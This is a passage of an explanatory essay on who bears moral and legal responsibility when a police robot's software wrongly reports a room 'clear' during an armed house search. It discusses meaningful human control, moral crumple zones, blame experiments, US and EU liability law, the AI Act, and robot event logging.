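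Something similar could happen on a small scale in a police department. The purchasing officer assumes that the trainer will explain the software's limits, the trainer uses the reseller's slides, and the supervisor assumes that the operator has learned what he needs. None of these omissions looks very bad by itself, but together they mean that nobody tells the operator how poorly the software finds people behind furniture. It then seems fair to blame the agency as well as its staff, because the agency gave nobody the job of finding out.

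### What counts as meaningful human control

Keeping a person "in the loop", a common answer to the gap, achieves little if that person approves whatever appears on the screen. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a stricter standard called meaningful human control, which has two conditions, tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the system, which includes people and procedures as well as the machine, to change its behaviour when the relevant human reasons or the relevant facts around it change. In the house search, the robot was sent in to learn whether an officer could safely enter. The camera did not reach the space behind the bed, a highly relevant fact that should have changed the report. The software showed "clear" anyway and the operator repeated it, so the search failed to track the reason for sending the robot.

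The tracing condition requires that people can trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in designing or using it. That person must understand what the machine can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose that in the house search, an engineer at the software company knows the miss rate, the operator knows there is a bed, and the supervisor knows there is a lodger, but nobody knows all three. On a strict reading, the search fails the tracing condition, even though many people were involved.

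Neither condition requires a person to command every movement. A robot that stops automatically before hitting someone may track its operator's reasons better than one he steers with a joystick, since he might react too late. The Barnstable search probably met both conditions, because Ragosa chose the rooms, judged the video and knew the robot well. An operator who controls the robot's every step but does not understand the label on his map may fail the tracing condition.

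Nyholm's questions for working out who is responsible for a military robot are also a useful check on tracing. The questions are who supervises the robot, who can start it, take it over or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch what it does, and who understands roughly how it works. A department should worry if the answer to each question is a different person, because the person who can stop the robot may not know when to stop it.

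### The moral crumple zone

A department that must name a responsible person risks naming someone who could not have prevented the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) write that such operators attract disproportionate blame despite having limited control.

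The operator in the house search could easily take the blame for harm that others helped cause. He is on the radio recording saying "clear", while someone in an office decided to buy the software two years earlier. An investigator who starts with the recording may never examine the purchase. Blaming the operator would be especially unfair if the robot had signaled him to take over and he had less time than a person needs to understand the situation and respond.

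An operator is a crumple zone only when the blame they receive is out of proportion to the control they had, so the term does not excuse this operator for failing to mention the space behind the bed.

The pilot of the police drone that hit a Cessna in Ontario was overloaded, flying and handling the radio at once. Blaming the pilot alone would ignore whoever arranged for one person to do both jobs.

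### What each of them could have done

Blame should therefore depend on what a person knew or should have known, how much time they had, what they had authority to do, and whether they had a real alternative. The table applies these factors to the house search, assuming nobody inside needed urgent help.

| | Knowledge | Time | Authority | Real alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Saw the bed; could tell that the camera did not reach behind it | A few seconds, which was enough to mention it | Could qualify his report or stop the search | Say "not seen: behind the bed" |
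| Supervisor | Knew that an armed man had gone in; could see the video between radio calls | Minutes | Could order, delay or cancel the entry | Ask what the camera had missed; send for a pole camera |
| Agency | Could have asked for the miss rate and tested the software | Two years | Chose the equipment, the training and the rules | Test with hidden role players; forbid "clear" reports based on software alone |
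| Software company | Knew the miss rate for hiding people, or could have measured it | The whole period of development | Designed the label, but did not run the search | Replace "clear" with "nobody detected" and show unseen areas |

The robot's manufacturer deserves little or no blame here, because the robot went where the operator sent it and its camera worked. The manufacturer would deserve more blame if, for example, the video had frozen without a warning on the screen. The officer deserves little blame for entering a room she could not check. Whether she should have fired depends on what she could see at that moment.

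The agency and the software company had far more time and better options than anyone at the scene, which is a reason to look at them first. How much blame they deserve depends on who knew the miss rate and whether they passed it on. If the company measured it and didn't disclose it, the company deserves most of the criticism, and an agency that had asked for it would have a good excuse. If the company disclosed the rate and the agency left it out of the training, the agency has no such excuse. If the training covered it and the operator still said "clear" out of habit, the fault is largely his. If he reported the gap and the supervisor sent the officer in anyway without a good reason, she is much more to blame than he is.

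Several of these failures could have happened at once, and blaming one party does not by itself reduce the blame on another. Finding that the company hid its test results, for example, would not by itself make the supervisor less to blame for acting in haste.

### How much police work should robots do?

How much police work robots should do depends partly on whether anyone would still have this kind of knowledge and control. In *Global Perspectives on Addressing Police Misconduct with Robocops*, Hamilton and Shackelford (2025) favour wider use. They argue that the key to reducing misconduct in face-to-face encounters between police and the public is to have fewer such encounters, and that robots can help. This is easy to see in a traffic stop, where an officer who never stands at the car window cannot drag the driver out or panic and shoot.

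Miller would restrict robots to specialised tasks under tight human control, because the rest of police work requires moral judgement. The law professor Ryan Calo also favours a limited role for robots. Tech Policy Lab's *Robot dogs have role in thoughtful policing, Co-Director says* (2025) quotes his warning that overusing them "will further dehumanize police to the public".

Fewer encounters would probably mean fewer chances for an individual officer to abuse someone. But if software made the decisions, some of the misconduct might move to the people who chose and configured it. When an officer unfairly stops drivers of one race, they can complain about him by name or badge number. If a program selected the drivers, the same unfairness could affect every stop in the city, and to complain about the people responsible, a driver would have to find out who trained the program and who approved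 it.

A remotely controlled robot could avoid much of this problem. If it only carried an officer's voice and camera to the car window, the driver could still complain about a particular officer, and neither of them could physically hurt the other. Which decisions the department hands over to robots therefore matters more than how many robots it uses. The argument for wider use seems fairly strong for robots that replace an officer's presence, but much weaker for robots that replace an officer's judgement.

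### Whom people blame

Experiments can measure whom people blame after an accident, but not who deserves the blame. The results still matter to officers, because supervisors, investigators and journalists are likely to assign blame in much the same way as the participants.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four online experiments with 1,801 people. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI system or another employee. An internal investigation found that the team had done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. Participants did not learn which partner had caused it. They used sliders to divide responsibility between the two on a scale of 0 to 100.

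The human employee received between 7 and 13 points more when the partner was an AI system. (A summary table in the paper lists the largest difference as 14, but the overall result for that experiment implies 13.) The effect was about as large for a filing error that made colleagues work overtime as for falsifying clients' finances. It also appeared when participants imagined doing the job themselves. In the fourth experiment, they gave themselves slightly over half of the responsibility when working with an AI system (55.6 points) and slightly under half when working with a colleague (45.3 points).

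Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI system as less free to choose what it does. In the second experiment, this perception accounted statistically for about 44% of the difference. But participants rated each partner's freedom after assigning responsibility, so some may have been justifying an answer they had already given. Whether the AI system seemed to have a mind did not explain the effect.

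Since the story gave no reason to blame either partner, Nyilasy and colleagues say that an even split would have been the correct response, but this is debatable. If a machine cannot deserve blame, then any blame that must be split between a person and a machine should all go to the person, and participants gave the AI system too much. A better answer might have been to blame neither, or to blame the bank for setting up the team badly, but the slider did not allow that. The experiments show that people blame a human more when the partner is an AI system, but not that the human got more blame than he deserved, which a moral crumple zone would require.

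A loan office is also very different from a siege. Nobody in these stories was in danger or short of time, and Nyilasy and colleagues say the effect still needs testing in policing. They did not register their analysis plans in advance, although the effect went in the same direction in all four experiments.

Yamazoe and Yamaguchi asked people who do dangerous work, but only 34 of them, all from one fire station in Himeji, Japan. Participants imagined an ambulance that could drive itself without anyone on board touching the wheel or pedals. If it crashed on an ordinary drive, 21 thought the crew would be the most responsible, 8 chose the driving system or its manufacturer, and 5 chose the fire department. For an emergency drive, the numbers were 19, 9 and 6. The 18 people who named the crew both times gave it about 85% of the total responsibility on average.

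This is a lot of blame for people who were not driving and might have been treating a patient. The profession may have accepted the role of moral crumple zone. But respondents may have assumed that the crew would be watching the road and could take over, which would make the blame more reasonable. Although respondents trusted the ambulance less in an emergency, 30 of the 34 named the same party in both conditions, which suggests that many were thinking about a crew's professional duties rather than the machine's reliability.

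Other research has found that blame shifts away from people on the scene. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi cite an experiment in which participants held manufacturers and the government more responsible for a crash when an autonomous vehicle caused it than when a human driver did. This is compatible with the bank experiments, which compared two employees with different partners, not a machine with a human driver. A person who works with a machine can get less blame than if she had worked alone but more than if she had worked with a colleague.

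How a robot is described also seems to affect how much people blame it, though the evidence is mixed. Stedtler and Leventi (2025), in *Who is responsible?*, make a philosophical argument about robot errors and review earlier experiments. In one of these, by Furlough and colleagues, people blamed a robot almost as much as a human when it was described as autonomous, but only about as much as environmental factors when it was not. This fits the finding that people blame an AI system less when they think it has little freedom. Another experiment in the review found the reverse, with people assigning more responsibility to partners who seemed to have less agency.

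If Furlough and colleagues are right, calling a police robot "fully autonomous" after an accident could shift blame onto a machine that cannot be held responsible, even if an operator was steering it throughout. Investigators should therefore establish what the robot was doing by itself before anyone describes it to a review board or the press.

They also need to guard against hindsight. Stedtler and Leventi cite research showing that people who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was. Once everyone knows the man was behind the bed, that looks like the first place anyone would check. A department could show the robot's video to ten operators from elsewhere, without telling them what happened, and ask each for a radio report. If eight also say "clear", the problem is probably how departments train operators, and punishing this one would do little to fix it.

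Stedtler and Leventi worry that blame often depends on power instead of fault, and that disadvantaged groups may get more than their share of it when robots go wrong. They write mainly about gender and household assistants, but rank could have a similar effect in a police department, where it is easier to discipline a junior operator than the chief who bought the software.

Officers may also refuse to work with a machine if they expect to be blamed for what it does. One of the Himeji respondents would not use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible for a crash while the system was driving. This precaution seems reasonable, since most of the respondent's colleagues named the crew as the most responsible party.

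## Legal liability and the evidence needed to establish it

In the United States, the lodger could get no compensation even if someone is to blame for the wound, mostly because of rules that courts developed long before police had robots.

### The lodger sues the police

A federal civil-rights statute, usually called Section 1983, lets people sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. The lodger would naturally sue the officer who fired, but a Fourth Amendment claim may fail because the officer was aiming at somebody else. In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), the Supreme Court held that police "seize" a person under the Fourth Amendment only when they stop that person by means they intended to use. Many lower courts have concluded that an officer who hits a bystander by accident has not seized the bystander, so the usual test of reasonable force does not apply.

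The lodger could instead claim a violation of due process, which is harder to prove. In *County of Sacramento v. Lewis* (1998), a case about a fatal police chase, the Court held that officers who have no time to deliberate violate this right only if they mean to cause harm unrelated to making an arrest. Nobody in the house search intended such harm.

Even if the lodger proved a violation, the officer could claim qualified immunity. This doctrine protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time, which in practice often requires an earlier case with nearly identical facts. *Regulating Police Robots* gives the example of *Baxter v. Bracey* (2018). An earlier case had established that police may not release a dog on a suspect who is lying down, but the court decided that this did not clearly forbid releasing one on a man sitting with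 his arms raised. In *Corbitt v. Vickers* (2019), another federal appeals court gave immunity to a Georgia deputy who fired at a family's dog and hit a ten-year-old child.

Robots will probably make it even harder for claimants to find a precedent that courts will accept. As *Regulating Police Robots* points out, each new sensor or use gives a court another reason to say that no precedent fits. An officer who fired after a robot wrongly reported a room clear could argue that no earlier case involved software that searches rooms. Because the technology is new, lawyers on both sides have to argue from older cases about dogs, car chases and other equipment.

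The supervisor is even better protected. Under *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), an official is liable under Section 1983 only for her own violation, not merely because she was in charge. The lodger would have to show that the order to enter was itself unconstitutional, and it would not be enough that the supervisor forgot to ask what the camera had missed.

Cities cannot claim qualified immunity, but *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978) makes them liable only when their own policy or custom caused the violation. A failure to train staff can count as a policy, but under *City of Canton v. Harris* (1989) the city must have shown "deliberate indifference" to people's rights. Under *Connick v. Thompson* (2011), a claimant ordinarily needs a pattern of similar violations to prove this, so a single bad search would rarely suffice. If search software had missed a hiding person in three earlier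 searches, and officers had unlawfully shot someone after each of them, the chief's decision to keep using it without new training would be stronger evidence of deliberate indifference. Even then, the claim would normally fail if no individual had violated the Constitution.

The lodger's best hope is probably an ordinary negligence claim under state law. In *Hayes v. County of San Diego* (2013), the California Supreme Court held that officers' tactical decisions before a shooting can make them negligent even if the final decision to fire, viewed alone, was reasonable. California also makes public employers pay for their employees' negligence at work. A lawyer there could argue that the operator carelessly left out the space behind the bed, which is much easier to prove than a constitutional violation. Other states give police broad immunity from negligence claims, so whether the lodger recovers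 the full cost of the wound or nothing might depend on the state.

If the officer did lose, she would be unlikely to pay the damages herself. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor, found in a 2014 study of large American police agencies that officers personally paid 0.02% of the money that claimants received in civil-rights cases. Their employers paid nearly all the rest. A lawsuit can still damage an officer's career, but the city has a far stronger financial reason than she does to change how searches work.

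### The wounded officer

Suppose the man behind the bed had fired first and wounded the officer. Workers' compensation, or an equivalent scheme for police, would cover her medical care and part of her lost wages, usually without her having to prove that anyone was at fault. In exchange, she generally could not sue the department for negligence, even if it had bought the software without asking how often it misses people. These schemes normally pay nothing for pain, so she would have good reason to look for someone else to sue.

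An officer injured by a robot could sue the companies that made it, because the bar on lawsuits protects only her employer. Robert Williams was probably the first person killed by an industrial robot, which struck him in a Ford casting plant in Michigan in 1979. His family sued the robot's maker, and a jury awarded them $10 million in 1983.

The officer has two main arguments under American product law. The first is defective design, where she would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. An obvious alternative is a label saying "nobody detected", with the unseen areas shaded. The second is failure to warn, which means the company did not tell users about a danger it knew or should have known about, such as a 40% miss rate for people who hide. The company would reply that it warned the department, and that the department failed to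 pass the warning on.

A case about body armour shows how the design argument could fail. Jimmy Linegar, a Missouri state trooper, died in 1985 when a bullet entered his side through the gap between the front and back panels of his vest. A jury awarded his family $1.5 million. In *Linegar v. Armour of America* (1990), an appeals court reversed the verdict because the vest had stopped bullets where it covered him and anyone could see where it did not. A robot's camera also protects only against what it covers. A trooper can see the gaps in a vest when he puts it on, but an officer at the front door who hears "clear" cannot know that the camera missed the floor behind the bed. The "clear" label therefore seems easier to attack than the camera. The company could fairly answer that the operator, at least, could see the bed.

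She might face another obstacle, because American courts disagree about whether software by itself is a "product". If a court treated it as a service, she would have to prove that the company was careless.

Some suppliers can also use the government contractor defence. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine helicopter pilot drowned because his escape hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design if the federal government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that only the supplier knew about. The defence protects federal decisions, so a company that sells a robot to a city police department would have trouble using it. It applies much more readily to a bomb robot built to an army's drawings than to the Spots that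 Immigration and Customs Enforcement is buying, because Boston Dynamics designed those for the general market.

### Dividing the bill between police and supplier

*Regulating Police Robots* proposes dividing liability according to how the harm occurred. If the robot works as designed and police use it to hurt someone unlawfully, police should pay. If police give it a proper task and it malfunctions, the supplier should normally pay, unless police sent it somewhere a malfunction was bound to be dangerous, such as a crowded subway platform. If the robot carries out a police instruction in an unforeseen and harmful way, perhaps both should pay.

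The false "clear" comes closest to a malfunction. For this case, the paper borrows an idea from the law professor Bryan Casey, who would let courts infer from the nature of an accident and the robot's data that its code was faulty. The supplier would then have to produce evidence to the contrary. This would help the officer a good deal, because the supplier has test results that she lacks.

The paper also suggests that police should face more liability as their robots become more autonomous, to discourage them from leaving decisions that need human judgement to the machines. That makes sense if the agency pays, but suing the robot's operator would create a moral crumple zone by law.

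The paper proposes a no-fault fund, like the one that compensates Americans injured by vaccines, for victims who would get nothing in court. Sellers and buyers of police robots would pay into it, and regulators would set the charge for each product according to its safety features and past claims. Qualified immunity would not matter, because victims would claim against the fund. The lodger would do much better under this scheme. Its weakness is the pricing, because so few injuries have been recorded that regulators would have almost no claims to use in comparing the robots' risks.

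### Product liability in the European Union

In Europe, the same two claimants would have a stronger case against the software company. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), explicitly treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness.

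A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. Courts must consider how the company presented the product, which would include its use of the word "clear". If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, they must also consider whether it failed to do so. A program sold to stop officers from walking in on gunmen is arguably such a product.

The directive also covers the faulty overnight update that a company's thorough checks miss. The company would be liable even if nobody was to blame, because it cannot argue that the defect arose after the sale if the defect came from an update under its control. It could avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, but showing that its own checks missed the defect would not be enough. Finland does not allow the scientific and technical knowledge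 defence, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

The operator's careless report also would not reduce what the company owes the lodger, because another person's contribution does not lower the company's liability to the victim. The company would have to pay the lodger and then try to recover a share from the police under national law. Many American states would instead divide the damages according to fault. The injured officer is in a slightly weaker position than the lodger, because a court may reduce her compensation for her own mistakes.

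The claimant must still show that the software caused the injury. The company would argue that the officer's decision to fire, rather than the software's label, caused the wound. Where a claimant faces excessive technical difficulty in proving the defect, the causal link or both, the directive lets a court presume whichever of these the claimant shows to be likely. But whether a false "clear" is likely to lead to a bystander being shot is a question of ordinary judgement, and a court could decide it either way.

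Which rules apply depends partly on when a product reached the market. The department in the house search bought its robot two years ago, so the older rules would apply to the machine, while the new ones could apply to detection software that reached the market after the changeover. It is less clear which rules apply when an old program receives a new update. Each country must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before that deadline, Reed Smith counted only three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and five with no known public progress. If a country is late, a victim generally cannot rely on the directive itself in a claim against a private company.

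None of this covers the police's own negligence, so the lodger would claim for it under national law, which in Germany usually makes the state liable instead of the individual official.

### Which police robots the AI Act reaches

The EU's AI Act tries to prevent such harm. It requires "high-risk" AI systems to record events automatically and to allow people to understand their limits, override them and stop them. Overseers must also stay aware of automation bias. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

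Most of these duties would not apply to the house search. The Act can classify a system as high-risk because of how it is used, and its list for law enforcement includes tools that assess the reliability of evidence or predict whether someone will offend. A separate entry covers remote identification by face. A program that reports whether a room is empty does not clearly belong to any of these categories. Strict duties would apply to the robot's software if it recognised the gunman's face, but they might not apply to software that wrongly reported the room clear and led an officer to enter while he was inside.

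A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a machine. But the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, removed machinery from the Act's direct application. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Those rules, set out in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), exempt purpose-built police machines. A bomb robot could therefore avoid both sets of requirements, while a robot dog sold mainly to factories probably could not. Under the Omnibus, software meant solely to assist a user also does not perform a safety function, which gives suppliers a reason to call their product an assistant.

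Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because of the word "exclusively", a police department is not exempt just because an army uses the same model.

| Kind of system | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, including those in law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
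| Safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A breach of these rules can help a victim win compensation because, under the product liability directive, a product is presumed defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. The breach does not by itself entitle the victim to compensation.

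### Commanders and courts in war

The doctrine of command responsibility can make an officer's superiors criminally liable in wartime. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing or about to commit the crimes; he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crimes; and the crimes resulted from his failure to control those forces properly.

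The doctrine of command responsibility works when a soldier uses a robot to murder civilians, but it works badly when the machine makes the mistake. It requires a crime by a subordinate, and a machine cannot form criminal intent or be punished.

The test of knowledge causes a separate problem. The test is whether a commander had warning of crimes that his forces were about to commit, and knowing a weapon's error rate is a different sort of knowledge. Suppose that an autonomous weapon wrongly identifies one civilian in 1,000 as a fighter, and a commander expects it to assess 5,000 civilians during a campaign. The chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The commander knows almost for certain that the weapon will misidentify somebody, but before any particular strike he has no reason to think that this one is wrong.

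Prosecutors could instead charge the commander for his own decision to use the weapon. They would not need a guilty subordinate, but they would still have to prove the intent that the particular war crime requires. The law of war also allows some accidental harm to civilians, so it would usually not be a crime if a reasonably tested weapon hit them by mistake. A commander who had seen the weapon attack three ambulances and sent it out again would be far more likely to be convicted.

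Civil courts are not much more promising. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives of the dead sued the US government and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims because US law protects the government from suits over combat, and the court extended that protection to the suppliers. In a 1996 diplomatic settlement, the government agreed to pay the families of the Iranian victims $61.8 million without admitting liability. No court decided whether the crew or the equipment was at fault.

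### The records investigators need

Most of these claims depend on what the operator saw and when. Witnesses to a shooting often remember such details badly. A useful log of the house search would contain at least the following.

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Robot's position and mode | Whether the camera could reach behind the bed, and whether a person or software was moving the robot |
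| Software version | Whether a recent update had changed the miss rate |
| Original sensor data | Whether anyone looking at the video could have seen the man |
| Recording of the operator's screen | What the operator had in front of him when he spoke |
| Commands | Where he pointed the camera, and for how long |
| Alerts | When the robot sent a warning, when it arrived and whether he acknowledged it |
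| Link quality | Whether the picture was live, late or frozen |
| Clock settings | Whether times from different devices are comparable |

The screen recording is easy to forget, because it exists only on the operator's tablet. Suppose investigators have the robot's log and the recorded radio channel, but not the tablet. They put together this sequence:

| Time | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:14:07 | Robot | Starts to pan its camera from the bedroom doorway, on the operator's command |
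| 21:14:16 | Robot | Software detects nobody and marks the room clear |
| 21:14:19 | Radio | Operator says "clear" |
| 21:14:21 | Robot | Starts to turn round, on the operator's command |
| 21:14:27 | Robot | Software detects a possible person beside the bed and sends an alert |
| 21:14:41 | Radio | Supervisor orders the entry |
| 21:14:58 | Radio | Shots |

The operator looks seriously at fault. As the robot turned, its camera showed part of the man from a new angle, and the software corrected itself. The operator then had 14 seconds to stop the order and 31 seconds to warn the officer, but he said nothing.

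The investigators then find the tablet. Its recording shows that it received no data from the robot between 21:14:22 and 21:15:03, so the alert the robot sent never reached the operator. Throughout that time, the screen still marked the back bedroom "clear", with no sign that the information was out of date.

The strongest case is now against the company that designed the screen, because a simple "no signal" warning would have shown the operator that he should stop the entry. There is also a case against the agency if its operators had reported such dropouts before. The operator can still be criticized for his first "clear", but he did not ignore a warning.

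A bad clock can mislead investigators in the other direction. Suppose the screen had not frozen, but the robot's clock was ten seconds slow. The log would show that the operator watched the video for 12 seconds before he said "clear", when the camera actually began to move at 21:14:17 and he spoke two seconds later, before it had crossed the room. Investigators could detect the error by comparing a sound that both devices recorded. If the robot's microphone logged the first shot at 21:14:48 and the radio recorder logged it at 21:14:58, they would need to add ten seconds to all the robot's times.

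### Flight recorders for robots

In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously record the robot's sensor data, decisions and actions.

The public seems to support the idea, at least for cars. *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour*, by Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues, describes a survey about a girl named Molly, who is hit by an empty self-driving car with no witnesses. Of the respondents, 73% expected a ban on driving by software that could not recall such a collision, and 12% did not. Most also wanted the software to store whether and when it had recognised a human as a human. Investigators of a false "clear" would want the same information.

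Some robots can already describe in words what they did and why. An investigator might find such an account easier to use than thousands of lines of data, but Salvini and colleagues warn that an explanation generated afterwards may not match how the system reached its decision. They also fear that judges who know little about AI will treat a robot's account as more accurate than a person's. Courts have already trusted simpler machines over people. British courts convicted hundreds of people who ran post offices, many of them based on shortfalls reported by a faulty accounting system called Horizon. English law presumed that the computer was working properly, and the defendants could rarely prove otherwise.

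Investigators cannot explain an accident from a recorder alone. In aviation, as Salvini and colleagues point out, they use it alongside other evidence. The death of Elaine Herzberg shows what a wider investigation can add. A self-driving Uber test car hit her in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, while the safety driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the driver's inattention was the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers badly and doing too little about the complacency that automation produces.

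The NTSB's approach is a good model for the house search, because investigators who aren't prosecuting anyone can ask who bought the software as well as who said "clear". US law also keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of civil trials for damages, which makes it easier for people to talk frankly. Canada's Transportation Safety Board, which likewise does not assign blame or liability, investigated the police drone that hit a Cessna. No equivalent body appears to exist for ground robots. The Policing Project would have an outside official, such as a state attorney general or inspector general, audit how police use robots, but this would be a routine audit, not an investigation that starts the morning after a shooting. Its model rules also suggest letting people sue over harm caused when police break the rules on robots. That could help the lodger considerably, since it might remove the need to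 prove a constitutional violation.

### Who holds the record

A recorder in a robot that searches homes would film bedrooms, children and people who have done nothing wrong. *Regulating Police Robots* suggests recording whole deployments and deleting the video after a set period unless it relates to an investigation, with looser limits for technical data that identifies nobody. The period has to leave injured people enough time to sue. The EU's product liability directive gives them three years after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, while the AI Act's minimum for keeping logs is six months. A department that deleted its logs after six months could destroy the evidence before the victim had found a lawyer. A reasonable compromise would be to keep technical data for several years, and video only from searches in which someone was hurt or complained.

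Companies object that detailed logs reveal trade secrets, but limiting who sees the logs addresses that concern better than not keeping them. European courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can protect its confidentiality. If the company refuses to disclose it, the courts will presume that its product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. American judges can also restrict who reads sensitive documents.

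Evidence is harder to obtain when only the manufacturer can read the robot's data. Salvini and colleagues note that investigators may need the manufacturer's help even when it is a party to the case. In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving its Autopilot system and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Tesla had said that it could not find key data from the crash, but an expert for the victims recovered the data from the car's computer. Few injured people could afford such an expert. Departments could reduce the problem by buying only robots that store their logs in a published format.

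The most serious objection may be that the police control the record. After a shooting, the department being sued also holds the robot, the tablet and the radio recordings. It can release only the video that helps its case, or lose the rest. The EU's presumption applies to a defendant who withholds evidence, so it does not solve this problem in a claim against the software company, where the police are not the defendant. In US federal court, a judge can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only after finding that the party who lost them meant to keep them from the other side.

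A better arrangement would take the choice away from the department. As soon as they had a connection, the robot and the tablet could each send an outside body, such as a state inspector general, an encrypted copy of their logs and a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change. Investigators could open the copies only if someone was hurt. The tablet's copy matters as much as the robot's because it may be the only proof that an operator never received a warning.
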